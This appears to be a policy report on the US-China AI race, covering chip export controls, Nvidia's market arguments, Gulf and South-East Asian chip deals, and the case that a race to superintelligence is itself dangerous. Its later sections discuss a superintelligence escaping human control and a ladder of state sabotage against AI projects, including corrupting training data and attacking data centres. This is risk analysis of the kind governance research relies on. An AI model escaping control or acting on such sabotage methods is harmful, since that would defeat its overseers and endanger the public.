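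A developer's effective computing power is roughly its number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, meaning how much ability it gets from each calculation. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. If both countries improved their algorithms fourfold a year, the effective gap would stay at 11 to 1. But developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose the extra chips let American developers improve eightfold a year while Chinese developers still managed fourfold:

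After one year: 11 × (8 ÷ 4) = 22

After two years: 11 × (8 ÷ 4)² = 44

The eightfold rate is only an illustration, but it shows what Anthropic means by "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Automating AI research would strengthen the effect. Today a country with few chips can still have many excellent researchers, as China does. Once AI systems do the research, the number of researchers also depends on the number of chips, and each new model is a better researcher than the last. China's human talent would then do less to make up for its shortage of chips.

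A large gap in compute can amount to a fairly short lead in time. The world's stock of AI compute grew about two and a half times in 2025. If China's chips grew at that rate and its algorithms improved fourfold a year, its effective compute would grow tenfold a year, and it would reach America's present level in a little over a year despite starting with one-eleventh as much. That is near the bottom of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by 2028. For the lead to lengthen after that, American progress would have to keep accelerating relative to China's.

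An American lead in chips might not produce a lasting lead in AI, for two reasons. Good ideas may become harder to find, so that each doubling of research effort yields less. Ideas can also leak, and a rival that learns which technique worked need not repeat the experiments that failed. Aschenbrenner thinks an insider could pass on the essential recipe in an hour-long call. If he is right, chip controls without tight security would still let China use the results of experiments the United States paid for.

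### The laboratories' commercial interest

American AI companies would gain from weaker Chinese rivals. Chinese developers offer cheap and often free models that put pressure on American prices, and while supply is short, every advanced chip that goes to China is one an American lab cannot buy. In the same paper that warns of authoritarian AI, Anthropic asks Congress to make clear that "distillation attacks" are illegal. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI, and all of these measures would help its business.

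The company has also accepted some costs. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 it became the only frontier developer to refuse service to companies anywhere whose majority owners are in China or other restricted countries. Chipmakers have an equally strong commercial interest in the opposite policy. The laboratories' interest doesn't refute their argument, but it is a reason to want outside evidence for the claims they are best placed to make, such as those about how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation.

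### The unproven decisive advantage

Critics doubt that a lead in AI models would bring as much power as the argument requires. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model does not obviously outweigh factories, energy, minerals and alliances. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

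Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, supports this point with history in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. China has also been slow to adopt some technologies, such as cloud computing, which its businesses use at half the American rate. Ding therefore doubts that China would overtake the United States even if its models were nearly as good. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may do more to encourage that than to protect an American lead.

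Defenders reply that software spreads faster than power lines. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new model's military abilities "in weeks, not years". It points to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is good evidence for cyber operations, which happen entirely on computers, but weaker evidence for drones or logistics, which need factories, training and new ways of working. Ding notes that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated AI's part in drone warfare.

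They also reply that AI, unlike electricity, could design its own successors. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Ding's article, complaining that he barely considers recursive self-improvement. Ding does offer one piece of evidence, from three OpenAI engineers who had AI write all the code for a product and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its work. That shows that organisations need time to adapt to AI, but a small trial with an early system is weak evidence of how far more capable systems would perform.

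Ding also complains that the predicted date keeps moving, from 2026–2027 in Amodei's DeepSeek essay to 2028 in Anthropic's paper. But Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast, and the original window does not close until the end of 2027.

Nuclear weapons pose a harder problem for the argument, since a country that can destroy its enemy's cities is difficult to dominate. Amodei answers that AI might locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, or that a state might gain control through surveillance and propaganda without giving its rival a clear moment to retaliate. He concedes that these things may prove impossible but considers the stakes too high to count on that. Seeking a lead as a precaution carries its own risk, because Beijing would have a reason to act first if it believed that an American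 lead would soon make its deterrent useless. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

Nobody has shown that a lead of a year or two would be decisive. The Gulf War analogy doesn't support the claim, because the coalition's advantage came from decades of weapons development, and Aschenbrenner simply assumes that AI would compress those decades. But some controls would be justified even if the lead brought only an advantage in cyber operations and intelligence well short of dominance, which is the narrower case made in Congress.

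### Governments that change

The premise about authoritarian governments depends on the United States remaining the better holder of powerful AI. An essay in *Current Affairs*, a left-wing magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American government that threatens other countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* raises a related worry about domestic use. Tools meant to defeat foreign autocrats could also make the American government more autocratic. When Amodei published his January 2026 essay, Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and supplied Claude to classified networks through Palantir, a company whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants.

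Amodei accepts much of this. He compares democracies with advanced AI to an immune system that can turn on the body, and ranks them second on his list of dangers, behind the CCP and ahead of AI companies. He would rule out mass domestic surveillance and propaganda, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Aschenbrenner prefers democracies for their ability to correct mistakes, not for the virtue of any particular government.

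Both also argue that AI could make a government's character permanent. Past dictatorships fell to coups, revolts or the death of a ruler, but a dictator with a perfectly obedient robotic army might face none of these. On this view, anyone who hopes China will become freer has a reason to keep powerful AI from its government until that happens.

That reply is a strong answer to the claim that time will solve the problem in China, but it applies equally to the United States. If AI can entrench whoever holds it, Americans need limits on their own government before powerful AI arrives. Chip controls don't provide those limits, and Amodei's domestic safeguards are still proposals, which an administration could ignore while enforcing the controls perfectly. The premise therefore holds only as long as American courts, elections and laws can restrain the government's use of AI.

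### Premises that evidence can test

China's shortage of compute is the easiest premise to check, because researchers can estimate how many chips its companies make, buy, smuggle and rent. The shortage could exist without holding back Chinese models. If it does hold them back, the American lead should grow when controls tighten and shrink when they loosen, after allowing for delays and for distillation.

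The claim about automated research implies a more specific prediction, that the number of months by which China trails should grow as AI does more of the work at American laboratories. If Chinese models stay the same number of months behind, then either ideas are leaking to China or extra compute is yielding less than Anthropic expects.

Records of military and commercial adoption can show how quickly better models turn into power, and other governments' behaviour can show whether they follow the leading country's rules. How each government uses AI is evidence of which would be worse to have in the lead. But only the event itself could settle whether superintelligence would let a country overwhelm a nuclear-armed rival.

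## The case for leading by selling American technology

Supporters of chip sales also want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they measure the lead by market share. They think America is winning if most of the world, including China, builds its AI on American chips, software and models, even if the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, proposed that year to judge the race by whether people around the world would be using American chips and models in five years, or Huawei chips running DeepSeek models.

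Supporters expect sales from a dominant market share to fund the next generation of American chips. Engineers abroad would learn American tools and design new products to fit them, which would make American technology the standard without a treaty. Governments that rely on American suppliers would also have a reason to accept Washington's conditions, including conditions on their dealings with China.

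### How CUDA keeps developers on Nvidia chips

The usual example is CUDA, software that Nvidia released in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for general calculation. A programmer writes one short routine, called a kernel, and the chip runs it on thousands of pieces of data at once. Nvidia gives the software away, but it runs only on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia and outside developers have written large libraries of ready-made kernels for the operations that neural networks use most. Most AI researchers never write a kernel. They work in PyTorch, a free programming framework that calls Nvidia's libraries in the background. PyTorch also runs on other companies' chips, so moving a simple model to one of them can be easy. A large training run is much harder to move, because engineers have tuned it to the memory and connections of a particular Nvidia chip. They would have to redo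 that work, find the new bugs and check that the model still learned as well as before.

Most of this cost is the same however many chips a company buys, while the saving from a cheaper chip grows with each one. Suppose that switching takes $50 million of engineering time and that a rival's chip does the same work for $5,000 less:

50,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 10,000 chips

In this hypothetical example, a company that needs 1,000 chips should stay with Nvidia, while one that needs 100,000 should switch. The pattern fits the industry. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia's CUDA software therefore has a weaker hold on the large companies that buy most of the chips than on smaller buyers. AI systems that write good code will probably weaken it further.

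Supporters of sales fear that restrictions would force Chinese developers to switch from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Every bug those developers fixed would make Huawei's chips a little more attractive to a buyer in Brazil or Egypt. American firms could therefore lose customers elsewhere because of a restriction aimed at China.

The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is weaker. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia took in about $17 billion from China and Hong Kong and spent $12.9 billion on research and development. But it made almost $73 billion in profit after paying for that research, so it could have lost all its Chinese sales without cutting its research budget.

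### Jensen Huang's argument

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls "a failure" in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and by October he put it at zero. He argued that China would have AI in any case, and that American policy could affect only whose technology it ran on. The Next Web reports that in December 2025 he told journalists American companies should have "the best and the most and first", while Nvidia offered China the most competitive chips it could.

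Huang also played down the military risk, telling CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese armed forces would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. This reasoning weakens the claim that sales create leverage, because a threat that deters the military would also give the rest of the Chinese state a reason to avoid the chips.

Huang was more cautious before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) still wanted the world's AI infrastructure "built on American technology", with the United States getting the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. He also defended open models as important to American innovation. But he did not ask for sales to China, and wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

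The senators focused mainly on smuggling. They questioned Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating, and about his relationship with one of its former executives. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, but conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, rejected the market-share view, saying in his opening statement that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security.

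Huang has a financial interest, since he owned about 3.5% of Nvidia in 2025. He also has unusual access to the administration. He sits on the president's science and technology council, and he told the senators that Trump had phoned him twice during a brief recent absence from his job. Some members of both parties distrust him. In December 2025 the Republican senator John Kennedy said of Huang that "he's not it" for objective advice on selling technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

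Nvidia's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its stated principles. The GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan bill of 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. That requirement is close to Huang's rule that America should come first, but Nvidia opposed the bill, arguing that it addressed a problem that did not exist. Warren accused Huang of lobbying to defeat the bill and repeated the charge in a later statement published by the Senate Banking Committee.

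### Sacks, the export programme and the Gulf deals

Sacks put more weight on countries other than China. He attacked the AI Diffusion Rule for treating friendly governments as smuggling risks and argued that it would drive them to Huawei. He thought diversion was easy to detect because AI server racks are about eight feet tall and weigh two tons each, so an inspector could visit a data centre and count them.

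Megaspeed's case suggests that inspection is harder than that. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that BIS officials checked the company's equipment and documents on site in June 2025. Seventeen months later, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies over a "significant risk" of diversion. Inspectors who count racks also can't tell who is renting them over a network.

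Sacks had interests of his own. He was a political appointee defending the president's policy and remained a partner in a venture capital firm. In November 2025 the *New York Times* found that he had 449 holdings in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied that he was profiting from his post, and the White House had given him ethics waivers.

The July 2025 action plan turned the market-share view into a programme. Under an executive order that Trump signed the same day, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete AI packages for export, including chips, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans and guarantees. Customers would find a package harder to replace than chips alone, because a hospital system that switched chips might also have to replace the models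 and applications that ran on them. Packages would also help American firms compete with Huawei, which can already offer chips, networks and cloud services together.

The largest deals came before the programme. During Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, Nvidia agreed to sell several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, equal to about a sixth of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. A preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The licences took longer, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of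 up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

The Emirati company G42 is the best evidence that selling American technology can bring influence. It agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But Washington had that influence partly because exports of advanced chips to the Emirates had required an American licence since 2023. If G42 had been free to buy as many chips as it liked, it would have had less reason to give up Huawei.

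The Emirati deal also raised a conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX, an investment company. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a Trump family business, to make a $2 billion investment. The White House has denied any connection between that investment and the chips.

### Will controls create a Chinese rival?

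Supporters of denial and supporters of sales make opposite predictions about China's chip industry. Huang and Sacks predict that controls will speed up Chinese self-sufficiency by giving Huawei a protected home market, and that Huawei will use the income and experience to compete abroad. Huang says this is already happening. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he describes Huawei as "flourishing in our absence" and says it has had a record year and its exports are growing.

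He overstates the case. Chinese companies would not be renting chips in Malaysia if they had all they needed. But Huawei is certainly looking for customers abroad. In August 2026 it was offering Egypt advanced chips and data centres, to Washington's alarm, according to InfoMoney's *Huawei mira contrato de IA no Egito* (2026), a Portuguese version of a Bloomberg report. That is still only an offer, and as long as Huawei makes only a small fraction of Nvidia's output, every chip it sends to Egypt is one that a Chinese developer goes without.

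Critics of the prediction point out that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015 aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. This is evidence against the claim that American controls started the effort, but the controls probably did speed it up. Before 2022, Chinese technology companies mostly ignored their government's wishes and bought Nvidia's chips, which were better. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to want a domestic supplier.

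Beijing's behaviour since the United States reopened sales is more damaging to the argument. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Within weeks Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and urged companies to avoid it. That November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects in their early stages. Chinese customs officers later held up the H200 as well. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

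Chinese companies still buy Nvidia's chips when both governments let them, with sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. But Nvidia can keep Chinese developers on CUDA only if Beijing lets them use it. Beijing also does not seem to have bargained hard for access. Stan reports that, according to the US trade representative, chip controls did not come up when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026.

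Defenders of chip sales can answer that Beijing became this wary only after three years of controls showed it that American supply was unreliable. That may be true, but it means the argument for selling was stronger in 2022 than it is in 2026. Selling chips now would not restore the trust that earlier restrictions destroyed, especially while American officials talk openly about getting China addicted to American technology.

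### Chips in short supply

While chips are scarce, an H200 sold to China also uses memory and factory capacity that could have gone into a chip for an American laboratory. Warren made this point in 2025 when she asked why Nvidia wanted to favour Chinese companies over American ones that needed the chips.

Nvidia replies that the H200 is an older product and that sales to China do not delay American orders. This is only partly convincing, because the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips compete for some of the same supplies. They come from closely related TSMC production lines and use the same general type of memory. The competition should ease as Nvidia moves to its next generation, Rubin, which uses a newer process and newer memory.

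A chip shortage also weakens the revenue argument for selling to China. When every chip has several willing buyers, Nvidia can sell the chips barred from China to other customers, so a ban costs it little. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia would lose more income from a ban, and the case for sales would be stronger.

### Third countries and the November rule

The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, and the reactions to it show how some of Nvidia's other customers respond when Washington limits supply. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over such sales. The countries' first responses differ, and it is too early to know what they will buy in the long run.

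Malaysia has a great deal to lose because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about US$30 billion (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). A property consultant there said projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could now struggle to find funding. A former project manager based in Shanghai thought up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia might never be built.

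Malaysia's government has mostly co-operated. It told data centres to follow the rule and to stop serving the blacklisted Megaspeed companies. It has also asked Washington for the names of firms importing Nvidia chips, because it says it cannot enforce the controls without them (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim would accept a separate American condition that chips US companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. He told parliament that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip industry (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). But he would not stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market.

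Singapore was more worried about its reputation. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there, since most went straight from the factory to other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong therefore thought the country could manage losing some trade. He said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Singapore also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests.

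Both governments accepted American conditions to keep American technology, as Sacks would hope. But they did so in response to a restriction, and they had no other supplier of equal quality.

Brazil comes closer to the outcome he fears. Washington never explained why it listed the country, but The Brazilian Report (2026) suspects in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* that the reason is a data centre that developers are building for TikTok at the port of Pecém. Queiroz (2026) writes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the rule could affect private data centres and a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy. On 3 December, Machado da Costa (2026) reported in *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* that Serpro, the government's computing company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install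 it in federal systems.

The rule probably did not cause this. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reports that Brazil was already planning in August to buy two AI supercomputers, one American and one Chinese. Lower prices were also drawing customers to Chinese suppliers. C-Level Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026), published the day Washington announced the rule, describes Chinese cloud services selling for 40% less and a large government contract for Huawei. But the rule gave Brazilian officials another reason to keep a Chinese supplier, since Washington can now block the sale of the American supercomputer.

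## The case that the race is the danger

People who want to withhold chips from China and people who want to sell them agree that the United States should try to stay ahead. Other researchers think the attempt could leave Americans worse off even if it succeeded. They are mainly worried about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. (The Trump administration's "super intelligence" is a broader term.)

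People who see the race itself as the danger make four arguments. The winner could lose control of the AI it built. A rival could attack to stop the winner from finishing. Whoever controlled the AI could use it against their own citizens. And by talking about a race, Americans could start one that China was not yet running.

### What follows if superintelligence is decisive

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is the most direct reply to Aschenbrenner and Amodei. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments understand this. It then argues that racing under those assumptions would be extremely dangerous.

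They take no position on how likely a country is to lose control of a superintelligence. But a system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too, so losing control of it would be at least as bad as losing the race. If their assumption about military advantage holds, an accident is also more likely. If AI improved slowly, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. AI would have to improve very fast for anyone to gain one, and safety methods that worked on one model might then fail on a far stronger one soon afterwards.

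In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the risk in an AI race with one from the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a chance of no more than three in a million. They warn that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more because falling behind seemed worse.

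War is the next danger, because a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to strike first. Katzke and Futerman think China might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. They see only three ways to avoid this risk. China might not realise how much superintelligence mattered, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide its project, but a project that large needs conspicuous buildings, power and staff. Or China might expect to win, which would require a race so close that neither side could spend months on safety.

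Better security at American laboratories would not solve the problem. It could stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but Beijing would then have more reason to attack.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing but are less sure that China would attack, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over what looks like ordinary computing. They think the risk of an attack would rise if one country's AI were visibly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

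An AI system that gave the United States a decisive advantage over foreign armies would give the few people who ran it the same advantage over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier. Amodei also worries about democracies misusing AI, but Katzke and Futerman blame the race itself, because a fast, secret project would give Congress, the courts and voters little chance to set limits.

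These arguments are strongest against people who expect the most from AI. Someone who wants better cyber defences or higher exports has not assumed that AI will overpower a nuclear state. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their case is therefore much stronger against a crash programme, such as the "Manhattan Project-like" effort that a congressional advisory commission recommended in 2024, than against ordinary research funding or limits on chip sales.

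### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues against a government project to build superintelligence first. It predicts that China would see such a project by satellite and act before it was finished. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both previously urged America to win. Schmidt chaired the commission that said in 2021 that the country must beat China in AI. Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

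Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each great power makes clear that it will disable any rival project that could produce a monopoly on superintelligence or escape human control. Because each expects sabotage, none makes the attempt. The threats form a ladder:

1. Spying on developers to learn what they are building.
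2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missile or other physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower rungs of the ladder would usually be enough. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might mistake sabotage for a bug. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles but could take several extra years, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it. They believe this kind of deterrence already exists by default, but want governments to maintain it by agreeing on the ladder, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, to prevent attacks on sites that only run chatbots.

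The weak point is deciding when to attack, because AI development is gradual, whereas a nuclear launch is a fairly distinct event. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line at AI that does AI research entirely by itself. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the amount of engineering that coding agents do. A government that waited for proof of full automation might act too late, and one that acted earlier might attack an ordinary commercial project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that better cyber defences would make the standoff more dangerous by leaving physical attack as the only threat.

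Supporters of MAIM want to keep chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licences that record each buyer, inspections of data centres, and chips that check their own location and shut down if someone moves them. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small rogue states, but also to stop smuggling to China. They hope China would guard its own chips the same way. They don't think the United States should try to be the only country with capable AI, and would rather it competed in making chips and drones.

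### What Beijing says it wants

The argument that Americans are starting a race depends on what China is already doing. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American defence and technology circles. China's later plans focus mostly on using AI. According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and deal with demographic problems.

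The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, comes closer to the American idea of a race, saying China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a system that outperforms everyone.

Several China analysts think the country's actions fit these documents. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years. The government has also made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, as a large state-led AGI project would require. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, says Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient, spread its use and build it into physical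 machines.

There is some evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan of investment, roughly $140 billion, and a report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Both are consistent with a government racing to superintelligence, but also with one that simply considers AI important to its economy.

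The public record suggests that Beijing is not running a crash programme. But a secret one is possible, and a government short of chips has good reason not to announce a race it would probably lose. Whatever the state's plans, Chinese companies might also reach superintelligence soon after American ones by copying their methods. The record is therefore stronger evidence that China isn't already racing than that it couldn't catch up if America slowed down.

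### How talk of a race could start one

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as arguing that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Transformer article draws on a paper he co-wrote about how technology companies have used the story.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The following year Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, said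 it would let China take the lead. In its submission on Trump's AI action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

Commercial motives do not make the warnings false, but race rhetoric can do harm even when the people using it are sincere. It can weaken safety rules at home, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls a "deregulation sacrifice". It can also make it harder for people in China to argue for caution. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

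That is one conversation, and nobody has shown that American speeches changed Chinese policy. Softer language alone is unlikely to reassure China, because chip controls and enormous American data centres would probably worry Beijing even if no official used the word "race".

### Would either country keep an agreement?

Many people who accept these dangers still think a race is unavoidable, because each country would expect the other to cheat. On this view, superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe it instead as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate this with invented scores, where a higher number is a better result. The American score comes first in each box:

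| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The United States should therefore hold back if:

10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9

With these scores, Washington would need to be only about 11% confident that Beijing would cooperate. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement.

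The answer depends heavily on the score for holding back alone. Katzke and Futerman call being at a rival's mercy a worst case, yet in their table it is only one point worse than a race between both countries. If that score were −50, Washington would need to be about 86% confident. They could reply that a race should also score very badly because it might end in war or lost control, which would lower the figure again. The dispute is about how much worse it would be to lose a race than to run one, and there is no good way to measure that.

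*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret if it had no way to check.

### The Trump-Xi talks of 2026

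Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Around the time of the May meeting, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Stan's September article on the next round of talks was headlined "The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing".

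The Washington summit produced more. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the summit. At the White House, Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control". Trump had written online that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times interpreted this as opposition to new guardrails in *'Under human control'* (2026).

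The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American text has "SI" where the Chinese text has "AI", and puts the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

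An incident channel could be useful even between rivals. Without one, if an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had ordered an attack.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent also spoke more narrowly of "major military actions" without defining them. An officer who approved an AI's recommendation within seconds might also satisfy the rule.

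None of these announcements limits how capable a model either country may build, provides for inspections or changes the chip controls. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan and technology competition among the questions the September meeting left unresolved. The two countries have also yet to finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, which may have to wait for a fourth meeting in Miami in mid-December. The AI talks may make an accidental war less likely, but they do not slow the race. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

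### What inspectors would have to check

To enforce a limit on superintelligence, each country would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were used for. The number and location of chips are easier to check than their use. Satellites can see the largest data centres, and their power supply is hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman would also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that report on themselves.

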